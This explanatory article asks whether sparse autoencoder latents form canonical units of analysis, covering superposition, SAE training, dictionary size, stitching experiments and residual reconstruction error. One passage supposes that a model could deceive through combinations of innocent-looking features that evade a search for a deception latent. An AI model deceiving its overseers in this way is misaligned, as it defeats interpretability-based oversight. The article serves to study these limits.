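# Are sparse autoencoder features canonical units of analysis?

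## Sparse autoencoders and the units they propose

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. It reconstructs each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something they can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. Some researchers conjectured that a large enough SAE would recover the network's own basic parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of such parts canonical if it is unique, complete and irreducible.

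Reverse-engineering a network requires identifying its parts before describing how they connect. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the programme much of its present shape by tracing such connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In that network, line detectors and simple curve detectors feed better curve detectors, which in turn feed detectors for circles and spirals. The quality of such an account depends on the parts it uses. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) also gives a practical reason to settle the parts early. The space of a network's possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the network, so nobody can search it or list its contents unless it splits into components that can be understood one at a time.

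### Why single neurons fell short

For any input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, with one entry per neuron. The neuron is therefore the obvious candidate for a unit of analysis, and many neurons in InceptionV1 do have a simple interpretation. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which can't be considered separately.

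The same problem occurs in language models. In a small model with a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also searched the layer for a neuron devoted to Arabic script, but when they checked each neuron's 20 strongest examples, Arabic appeared only once. The layer did represent Arabic script along a direction with sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, so anyone examining the neurons one by one would have missed it.

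The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap, and a reading along one direction picks up interference from others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and found that superposition occurs despite this interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

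The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why sparsity matters. Two independent features are each present with probability *p*, and a layer stores both in a single number *h*. The first feature adds 1 to *h* and the second subtracts 1. Reading the positive part of *h* as the first feature and the negative part as the second fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 1%, this nonlinear readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Sparse features can therefore share storage with little error, provided the readout is nonlinear.

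Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, without superposition. For example, two features can lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained models with so few active neurons that superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features. The model's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Because of this result, they stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one feature and chose to decompose ordinary models after training.

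### Features as directions

If neurons are the wrong axes, the natural next guess is that features lie along other directions in the same space. The linear representation hypothesis states this as an equation:

x ≈ a₁(x)·w₁ + a₂(x)·w₂ + … + a_d(x)·w_d

Here x is the activation vector, *d* is the number of features, each w is a fixed direction in activation space, and its coefficient a is the strength of that feature on the current input. With superposition, *d* exceeds the number of dimensions *n*, and most coefficients are zero on any one input. The hypothesis can fail, because a property that the model represents as a curve or a circle does not fit a single direction with a single coefficient.

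In a trained network, nobody knows the directions, their number or the coefficients. Estimating them from a large sample of activation vectors is a classic problem called sparse dictionary learning, which has established algorithms. Bricken and colleagues tried several and deliberately chose the weaker SAE, because it scales to billions of samples and because they worried that a stronger, iterative solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE has nearly the same architecture as one layer of the network, so its ability to recover features should be similar. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers who repeated it left open whether it holds empirically.

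### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the form that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use for the Qwen3 language models, with simpler letters for the matrices:

f(x) = σ(E·x + e)

x̂ = D·f(x) + c

The input x holds *n* numbers. The encoder matrix E has *m* rows and *n* columns, and e is a list of *m* offsets. The function σ sets negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, to zero. What comes out, f(x), is a list of *m* activations that are zero or positive, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*. The decoder matrix D has *n* rows and *m* columns, c is a list of *n* offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, e, D and c to make the following loss small on average:

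loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x))

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some designs add an auxiliary term to revive elements that have stopped firing.

Each of the *m* elements is called a latent. Its row of E and its offset determine when it fires, and when it does, it adds its column of D, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and *m* is the dictionary size.

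Two dimensions and three latents are enough to follow the arithmetic by hand. Let the decoder directions point 120° apart, an arrangement that also appears in trained toy models:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose all offsets are zero, σ is the ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), and the rows of E are the same three directions. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, then x = 2·d₂ = (−1, 1.73). The encoder multiplies x by each row and gets −1, 2 and −1. The two −1s are interference, which arises because three features share two dimensions. The ReLU replaces them with zero, leaving 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2·d₂, which is exactly x.

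If the first two features are present together, each with strength 1, the input is x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder now computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two latents fire, but at half strength, so the reconstruction (0.25, 0.43) is half as long as it should be, with a squared error of 0.25. An encoder whose rows can differ from the decoder directions can fix this. With rows (1, 0.58), (0, 1.15) and d₃, it computes 1, 1 and −1, and the reconstruction is exact. It also still handles each feature on its own. This is one reason to let the encoder differ from the decoder. No encoder can handle the case in which all three features are equally present, because the directions sum to zero and the input is the same as when no feature is present.

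### Latents, features and the usual measures

In this literature, "feature" often refers both to a property that the model represents and to an element that an SAE has learned. Calling the learned element a "latent" leaves open whether the two match. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe a latent that fires mostly on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The latent does not fire on some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. It is fair to call this an Arabic latent, but it is a further claim that the model has a single Arabic feature and that this latent matches it.

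Comparisons of SAEs often report L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. Suppose the data consist of four equally frequent inputs, d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₁ + d₂. The three-latent SAE then has an L0 of 1.25, since three inputs use one latent and the fourth uses two. Its explained variance is about 93% with the first encoder and 100% with the repaired one.

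Researchers compare latents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones; for d₁ and d₂ above it is −0.5. Its main use is to match latents across SAEs. In two SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, a pair of latents with a cosine similarity of 0.99 fired strongly on the same text and raised the probability of similar next words. Bricken and colleagues instead compared when latents fire, which takes more computation. The two measures agree well for similar latents, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 where the cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. Below that level, the decoder direction is a less reliable indication of what a latent does.

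### Ways of enforcing sparsity

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. The original design combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations. Because this penalty grows with the size of each activation, it pulls activations below the values that would reconstruct best. Designers must also fix the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

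TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest encoder outputs on each input, which sets L0 directly but gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK selects the largest outputs across a whole batch, which fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets individual inputs use more or fewer. After training, a single global threshold replaces the selection across the batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. Its loss penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. That number changes in jumps, so training needs approximate gradients.

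### Two settings the user must choose

In every design, the researcher must choose the dictionary size *m* before training and set the sparsity through *k*, λ or a target L0. The loss does not determine either choice. Suppose the two-dimensional example has a fourth latent with the direction d₁ + d₂, and the encoder uses the four decoder directions as its rows and keeps only the largest output. The autoencoder then reconstructs all four inputs exactly, using one latent for each. L0 falls from 1.25 to 1 without reducing accuracy, so four latents score better on the usual measures, although three directions generated the data.

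For real models, the correct dictionary is unknown, and researchers have found no measure that can substitute for knowing it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer and focused on one with 4,096. They hoped the best dictionary would be the one that minimised a single score, the total information in the code and the data together. That score did not track how interpretable the latents were, so they relied instead on a mixture of inspection, firing rates, reconstruction error and toy models. They also stayed agnostic on whether a network really is composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

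Reconstruction error gives no natural stopping point for dictionary size in the range that Leask and colleagues tried on GPT-2 Small. They doubled the dictionary seven times, from 768 latents to 98,304, and the mean squared error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, by smaller amounts towards the end. Choosing a sparsity level is no easier. For one of the Qwen3 models, He and colleagues set dictionary sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 and target L0 values of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 barely changed the explained variance, but it generally brought the model's performance closer to normal when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Two reasonable measures of fidelity can therefore lead to different choices of L0.

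The number of latents is therefore not a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. They also cite a caution from the team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish that the model has 30 million features. Training a second SAE with a different size or sparsity produces a different list of latents, and nothing in the training procedure identifies either list as the model's own.

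## What would make a set of units canonical

The training loss doesn't determine which list of latents is the model's own, so researchers need another standard to pick one. They could use the three criteria that Leask and colleagues set for canonical units. A set of units is unique if it has no variations, complete if it includes all necessary features, and irreducible (or atomic) if none of its units divides into smaller components. Leask and colleagues credit each criterion to an earlier work, and the passages they draw on are a conjecture, a goal and a definition. They are uncertain whether any set meets all three criteria.

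### Where the criteria come from

The idea that canonical units should be unique comes from Bricken and colleagues, who conjecture that dictionary learning with an unlimited dictionary size would return an idealized set of "true features". They use this to explain feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent. On their account, a small dictionary represents about the same information as the true features, but less specifically. Dictionaries of different sizes should therefore disagree, and the conjecture implies a single answer only in the limit. They also allow that there may be no such answer. If a model represents some property as a continuous curved surface, a finite list of single directions may not describe it uniquely, and the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question.

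The limit is a poor standard if taken literally. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, cites an observation by Leo Gao of OpenAI that an SAE with enough latents can devote one to every data point. It then reconstructs its training data perfectly with one active latent per input, but it has only memorised that data. The conjecture therefore needs a rule, other than reconstruction error or L0, that stops the dictionary from growing past the true features.

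Leask and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* on completeness, which that paper presents as a goal for AI safety. Elhage and colleagues want to "identify and enumerate over all features" so that someone could check each one. This is a reason to want a complete list, but it doesn't show that one exists. They also tentatively define features as the properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Smith points out that this definition makes sense only if such properties are real and large networks do give each of them its own neuron.

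The formal definition of irreducibility comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) and covers features that occupy several dimensions. Such a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, do not.

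A single direction has only one coordinate and can't be split into two groups, so every SAE latent meets this definition automatically, including one for "blue square". Leask and colleagues therefore use the word in a different sense, asking whether a latent's decoder direction is a combination of simpler directions. They look for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Units can also be too small. Seven latents for the days of the week are each one-dimensional, but if the model computes with the circle that the days form together, each latent is only a fragment of the unit the model uses.

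Uniqueness needs a rule for when two sets count as the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering the directions in one and multiplying each by a nonzero number gives the other. Ignoring order and scale is harmless, since neither affects what the dictionary can reconstruct. They also argue that training runs must agree before questions of completeness and irreducibility arise. A canonical set does require this agreement, but agreement doesn't establish uniqueness, because runs that share their data and architecture can agree while a different dictionary size gives a different set. Completeness can also be studied before agreement is established, since researchers can measure what one dictionary leaves out without a second run.

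### What the criteria are relative to

The phrase "all necessary features" leaves open what the features are necessary for. Which features are necessary depends partly on the layer. The eight GPT-2 Small SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared all reconstruct activations at layer 8. A set that is complete for that layer may lack features that the model computes and uses only in earlier layers, and features that it computes only in later ones.

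Whether a feature can be broken into parts also depends on the inputs. If every blue object in the data is square and every square is blue, one latent for "blue square" accounts for the activations as well as separate latents for "blue" and "square" would. Only other inputs, such as blue circles, could show that the latent is a combination. Engels and colleagues include this dependence in their definition by taking probabilities over the inputs on which a feature is active. For example, latitude and longitude are independent if a body of text mentions places spread evenly over a rectangle. But if all the places lie along a curved coast, each coordinate gives information about the other, and no rotation removes the connection.

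A definition of completeness must also specify how much error is allowed. Depending on the limit set on mean squared error, all of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries of Leask and colleagues could count as complete, or none of them. Because mean squared error is an average, it also gives little weight to rare features. Leaving out a feature that appears with strength 1 in one input in a million adds at most about a millionth to the error, however much the feature matters when it appears.

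Leask and colleagues avoid choosing a tolerance by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checking whether the error falls. If it does, the smaller dictionary was incomplete. If it doesn't, both dictionaries may still lack the same features. Likewise, a single disagreement between runs refutes uniqueness and a single successful decomposition refutes irreducibility, but many failed attempts to find either would not show that those two criteria hold.

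### Accounting for activations or for computation

SAE training uses only a layer's activations, not what the rest of the network does with them. Suppose a layer holds two independent numbers, *u* with variance 99 and *v* with variance 1, and the next layer uses only *v*. A dictionary that covers only *u* explains 99% of the variance but captures nothing that the next layer uses.

Leask and colleagues are looking for units that together explain the network's function, which concerns computation, but reconstruction error measures how well a dictionary accounts for activations. Bricken and colleagues consider both. They call a decomposition good if people can interpret when each unit fires and what it does downstream, the two interpretations agree, and the units explain a significant part of the layer's function, as measured by the model's loss. SAE training doesn't use downstream effects,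 so when a latent's effects make sense, that is evidence that the latent reflects something about the model as well as the data.

Whether two units count as the same can depend on how they are compared. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each transformer had a latent for Arabic script. The activations of these two latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair of latents fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated.

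Bricken and colleagues attribute most of this gap to interference among tokens that were already implausible. Both "pone" latents strongly raise the score of the full stop that comes next. When they weighted each latent's activity by its effect on the token that actually followed, the result agreed well with the comparison of activations. They therefore accept similar activations as a good sign of similar function, but only for one-layer models, where a latent's effect on the output is approximately linear.

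The two standards can also disagree about what is irreducible. One of the larger dictionaries trained by Bricken and colleagues has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. In the activations, "the in physics" looks like a combination of "the" and "physics". But if the model represented these separately, its scores for the next word would be the sum of two effects, and a sum can't single out a word that is likely only when both are present. A dedicated unit for the combination allows sharper predictions. Bricken and colleagues think that models use such units to some extent, although they admit that the sparsity penalty alone could produce the same latents. If they are right, splitting such a latent would simplify the description of the activations but misdescribe the computation.

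### Why no two criteria imply the third

Small examples with known features show that the criteria are independent. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of the variance they capture, can give a set that is unique and complete but not irreducible. Suppose "blue" points in the direction (1, 0) and "square" in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and each appears with strength 1 in a random tenth of the inputs, independently of the other. The principal components are then (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89).

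The first component captures four times as much variance as the second. Because the variances differ, the analysis always gives the same two directions, apart from their signs. Together, the two components reconstruct every input exactly. But each component mixes blue and square, which vary independently. Blue and square each raise the reading on the first component by 0.89, so that reading alone can't distinguish them. On the second component, blue raises the reading by 0.45 and square lowers it by 0.45.

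A set can also be complete and irreducible without being unique. Suppose the activations lie in a plane and have two independent coordinates, *x* and *y*, each normally distributed with variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by any angle therefore gives two new coordinates that are also independent. Each pair of axes is complete and each axis is one-dimensional, so infinitely many pairs meet both conditions. Only further structure in the data, such as sparsity, could single out one pair.

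A set of units can be unique and irreducible without being complete. Suppose there are ten features with perpendicular directions and strength 1. Two of them each appear in a tenth of the inputs, and the other eight each appear in one input in 10,000. An SAE with two latents would find the two common features on every run and explain more than 99% of the variance, but miss the other eight. This result is unique only for a fixed dictionary size. However, a rule that keeps only features present in at least 1% of the inputs would return the same two from any larger dictionary that recovers them.

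### The weak and the strong feature hypothesis

A list of directions can be a complete account of a network's computation only if the network works with directions throughout. Smith separates two hypotheses that researchers often treat as one. He uses "atom" for a direction in activation space that has a specific function in the model. The weak hypothesis is that atoms represent some or many of the features a network uses, and the strong hypothesis is that they represent all or the vast majority. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features gives little evidence that networks have no other kind.

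He also identifies a separate assumption, monosemanticity, which says that each atom has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together with the strong hypothesis, it implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. But the strong hypothesis could be true even if monosemanticity is false. For example, a network might count how many times it repeats some internal procedure, as a program counts passes through a loop. An atom could hold that count, but nobody could understand it from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

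The main argument against the strong form uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule without containing anything that represents the rule. For example, a network may move chess knights correctly because many circuits and heuristics jointly produce legal moves, with no "knight rule" feature among them. Although the example doesn't show that language models work this way, it does show that knowledge shown in a model's behavior is poor evidence for a matching feature that researchers have yet to find. Smith thinks inferring features from behavior is a key motive for expecting far more features than SAEs have found so far.

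Commenters on the essay questioned whether the strong hypothesis could be tested. One argued that existing methods can't distinguish between the hypothesis being false and it being true of features that people can't interpret. Another asked what experiment could do so even in principle. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the scheme would count against the hypothesis, and he cited the paper by Engels and colleagues as evidence against independent one-dimensional features.

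A reader then suggested that a transformer's MLP layers already refute the hypothesis, because they apply nonlinear functions to their input. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but added that *Toy Models of Superposition* had introduced the idea that such layers mainly manipulate directions and that the rest is noise. He also noted that people often defend the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. The three criteria for canonical units are easier to test than the hypothesis, since each can fail separately once researchers specify the layer, the inputs and the tolerance.

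In the discussion, Smith also narrowed the weak claim, conceding that the uncontroversial evidence shows only that networks represent some things along directions, and that "some or many features" goes a little further. He became more confident in rejecting the strong claim, and wrote in a later review of the essay that its title should have said the hypothesis is wrong. He argued that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature understands the concept. That argument applies to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. Canonical units need not have a human meaning, so it doesn't count against them. But tacit representation would make any list of directions incomplete.

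Smith also wrote in the comments that strong versions seem to predict that wide enough or well-tuned SAEs should converge on a set of ground-truth features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

### What canonical units would add

Latents can be interpretable, monosemantic or useful without being canonical. A "blue square" latent is easy to interpret and arguably has one meaning, but it can be split into "blue" and "square", so it isn't irreducible. Monosemanticity is also hard to define. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. Usefulness depends on the task. When Smith studied the circuit that small models use to handle relative clauses, he found several latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. In the text from the whole dataset where these latents fired most strongly, many of them had a more specific role.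 They helped explain the circuit, whether or not they were the model's basic units.

Universal features, those that recur in different models, are not necessarily canonical either. Bricken and colleagues matched each latent from one of their transformers to the most similar latent from the other and found a median activation correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that most latents aren't accidents of a single run. However, two similarly trained SAEs on similar models could learn the same combinations of features and miss the same rare ones. A model could also have a canonical set that no other model shares.

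A canonical set of units would let researchers reuse one another's work. Song and colleagues point out that if the latents change from run to run, researchers must interpret them again each time. Methods that steer a model or remove a bias by changing particular latents also assume that those latents are well defined.

A larger benefit is that researchers could rule things out. With an incomplete dictionary, a researcher learns much less from failing to find a latent for deception than from finding one. The feature may be too rare to affect the reconstruction error, it may be spread over latents with innocent labels, or another training run might have found it. With a canonical set, the absence of a unit for deception would be informative, provided the set accounted for the model's computation on the relevant inputs. Even then, the model might deceive through a combination of other units,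 just as a chess network might move knights correctly without a feature for the rule. Researchers would therefore also have to study how the units interact.

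## Completeness: what a dictionary leaves out

To see what a dictionary leaves out, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE into another, a method they call SAE stitching. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs and to two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The Gemma Scope pair reconstructs layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

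If two SAEs reconstruct the same layer, their decoder directions lie in the same activation space, so a researcher can build one reconstruction from latents of both:

x̂ = Σ f_i(x)·d_i + Σ g_j(x)·h_j + c

The first sum runs over the latents kept from the smaller SAE, with activations f and decoder directions d. The second runs over the latents borrowed from the larger SAE, with activations g and decoder directions h. Each borrowed latent keeps its encoder, so it fires on the same inputs as it did in the larger SAE. The offset c is an average of the two SAEs' offsets, weighted by the number of latents each contributes. The weighting hardly matters for the GPT-2 SAEs because their offsets have cosine similarities of at least 0.997.

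The simplest experiment adds one latent from the larger SAE to the intact smaller one. Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent if the error falls and a reconstruction latent if the error rises. In the second case, the error rises because the stitched SAE now adds the same component twice.

Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" classifies each latent in the larger SAE by its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counts as novel if this maximum is below 0.7 and as a reconstruction latent if it is above. For Gemma Scope, the threshold is 0.4. The paper sets both thresholds after exploring how the error changed when latents were added one at a time.

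Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE. To choose which, Leask and colleagues link a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold. The links divide the latents into connected groups, and each swap replaces a group's latents from the smaller SAE with its latents from the larger one. A typical group has one broad latent from the smaller SAE and two narrower ones from the larger SAE, but some latents in the larger SAE link to several in the smaller one and may be combinations of them.

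They converted the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, and continued in the same way up to 12,288 latents. Adding latents raises L0, and swapping lowers it on average. They report that both steps reduce the error on average. But most swaps raise the error in a plot that leaves out outliers, which suggests that a few swaps account for much of the reduction from swapping.

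### What the novel latents show

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) have no close match in the smallest. Differences between training runs could explain only a small part of this. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, so 6% would count as novel.

One of the 657 latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's mean squared error is 2.70 on inputs where this latent doesn't fire and 3.29 where it does. The larger SAE's error also rises, from 2.23 to 2.52, but only about half as much. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern.

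Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE lowers its error by almost 10%. The full difference in error between the two SAEs is 18%, so missing information accounts for about half of it. The rest comes from replacing the smaller SAE's latents with ones that describe the same information more precisely.

The error keeps falling in the larger dictionaries:

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
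|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 also rises over the first two doublings, so the extra active latents may explain part of the improvement. From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 hardly changes, but the error falls by another 40%.

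This is good evidence that the small dictionaries are incomplete, but it doesn't show that every dictionary is. Stitching can only find gaps that a larger SAE fills, so it can't show whether the largest one is complete. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. After seven consecutive falls in error, an eighth is likely, but a lower error doesn't always mean the larger SAE has found a missing feature.

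Suppose a layer represents some quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1. A small SAE covers the circle with three directions 120° apart and uses one at a time, while a larger SAE has six directions 60° apart. The three extra directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to their nearest neighbours, so they count as novel. For a point lying exactly along one of them, the small SAE has a squared error of 0.75, and adding the extra latent reduces it to 0.25. The extra latents describe the circle more finely, but they don't represent a feature that was missing from the small SAE.

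The similarity threshold can also mislabel a latent. If a smaller SAE has latents for three perpendicular features, a latent that combines them in equal parts has a similarity of 0.58 to each. It counts as novel at a threshold of 0.7, although it contains nothing new and adding it would raise the error. The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between models, because a latent with a maximum similarity of 0.5 counts as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma. The evidence for incompleteness is therefore strongest where Leask and colleagues measured the change in error directly.

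Testing on new inputs would reveal a dictionary that had only memorised its training data, but not one that kept dividing a circle into smaller arcs. If a larger dictionary's lower error is taken as evidence that a smaller one is incomplete, then even a dictionary that contained every feature of the model could look incomplete.

### Rare concepts in very large dictionaries

Researchers can avoid relying on a larger SAE by listing concepts and searching the dictionary for each one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet. Besides the dictionary of 34 million latents mentioned earlier, they trained two with about 1 million and 4 million, all on the model's middle layer. They gave the model a prompt naming each concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the prompt's last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each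 latent, and a human rater judged whether the explanation singled out the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name many of their streets, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found. They then searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

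In all three SAEs, a concept was more likely than not to be in the dictionary if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Live latents are those that fire at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The three SAEs had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million of them; the other 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead. The largest SAE therefore had roughly even odds of including a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, even odds of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live latents, over 80 times as many.

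The rule comes from three SAEs on one layer of one model, and its cause is unclear. A rare concept may lack a latent because it appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text, or because it appeared too rarely in Claude's training text for the model to develop a separate feature for it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the two sets of text were very similar. The search could also miss a latent that ranked below the top five on the prompt.

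Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a latent for New York City could still identify it by combining latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". If the model itself represents boroughs this way, a dictionary with no borough latents could be complete, which weakens their inference from the boroughs.

As of 2026, the largest open dictionaries are much smaller than the one for Claude. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It provides SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, but SAEs with a million latents at only four depths in each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models of up to 35 billion parameters, with SAEs of 32,000 to 128,000 latents. If the frequency rule held for these models, even the million-latent dictionaries would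 probably lack a dedicated latent for most concepts rarer than one in a million tokens.

A larger dictionary for one layer may not solve the problem. McDougall and colleagues point out that a model can spread a single feature over several layers, in which case SAEs trained on each layer separately give an incomplete picture. They therefore also trained dictionaries that reconstruct four layers together.

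### Structure in the remaining error

Another way to look for missing features is to examine what an SAE fails to reconstruct, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) did in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started from a finding by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI that a power law plus a constant best describes how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. If that trend continued, some error would remain at any dictionary size.

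Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the activation vector x to the SAE's error on it. They call the part this map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". Features missing from the dictionary should contribute mainly to the linear error. For example, suppose x = a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂, where the two directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has a latent only for d₁. The error is then a₂·d₂, the projection of x onto d₂, which is a linear function of x. If the SAE instead has both latents, but the second is inactive when a₂ is below a threshold, the error jumps at that threshold and no linear map can reproduce it exactly.

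The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error on about 97,000 activation vectors held out from the fit, depending on the model, layer and SAE. This share falls as the dictionary grows, which is expected if larger dictionaries learn some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stays at roughly the same fraction of the total variance across dictionary sizes when L0 is fixed. In some other layers, it falls slightly as the dictionary grows. Raising L0 also reduces the nonlinear error.

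Larger dictionaries have less reconstruction error, but they tend to do worst on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes token by token and found that the size of the small SAE's error predicted much of the variation in the size of the large SAE's error.

They suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes introduced by the SAE and contains few features that the SAE has yet to learn. To test this, they took a 16,000-latent SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit their suspicion but are small, and the nonlinear error must contain considerable structure for an SAE to explain 41% of its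 variance.

Poorly chosen feature activations are unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions and replaced the encoder with a search for better feature activations on each input. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. The linear part of the error is also hard to interpret. It may include dense components of the model's activations that no sparse dictionary would capture, so its size can't be used to count missing features.

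Both parts of the error, including the nonlinear part, affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

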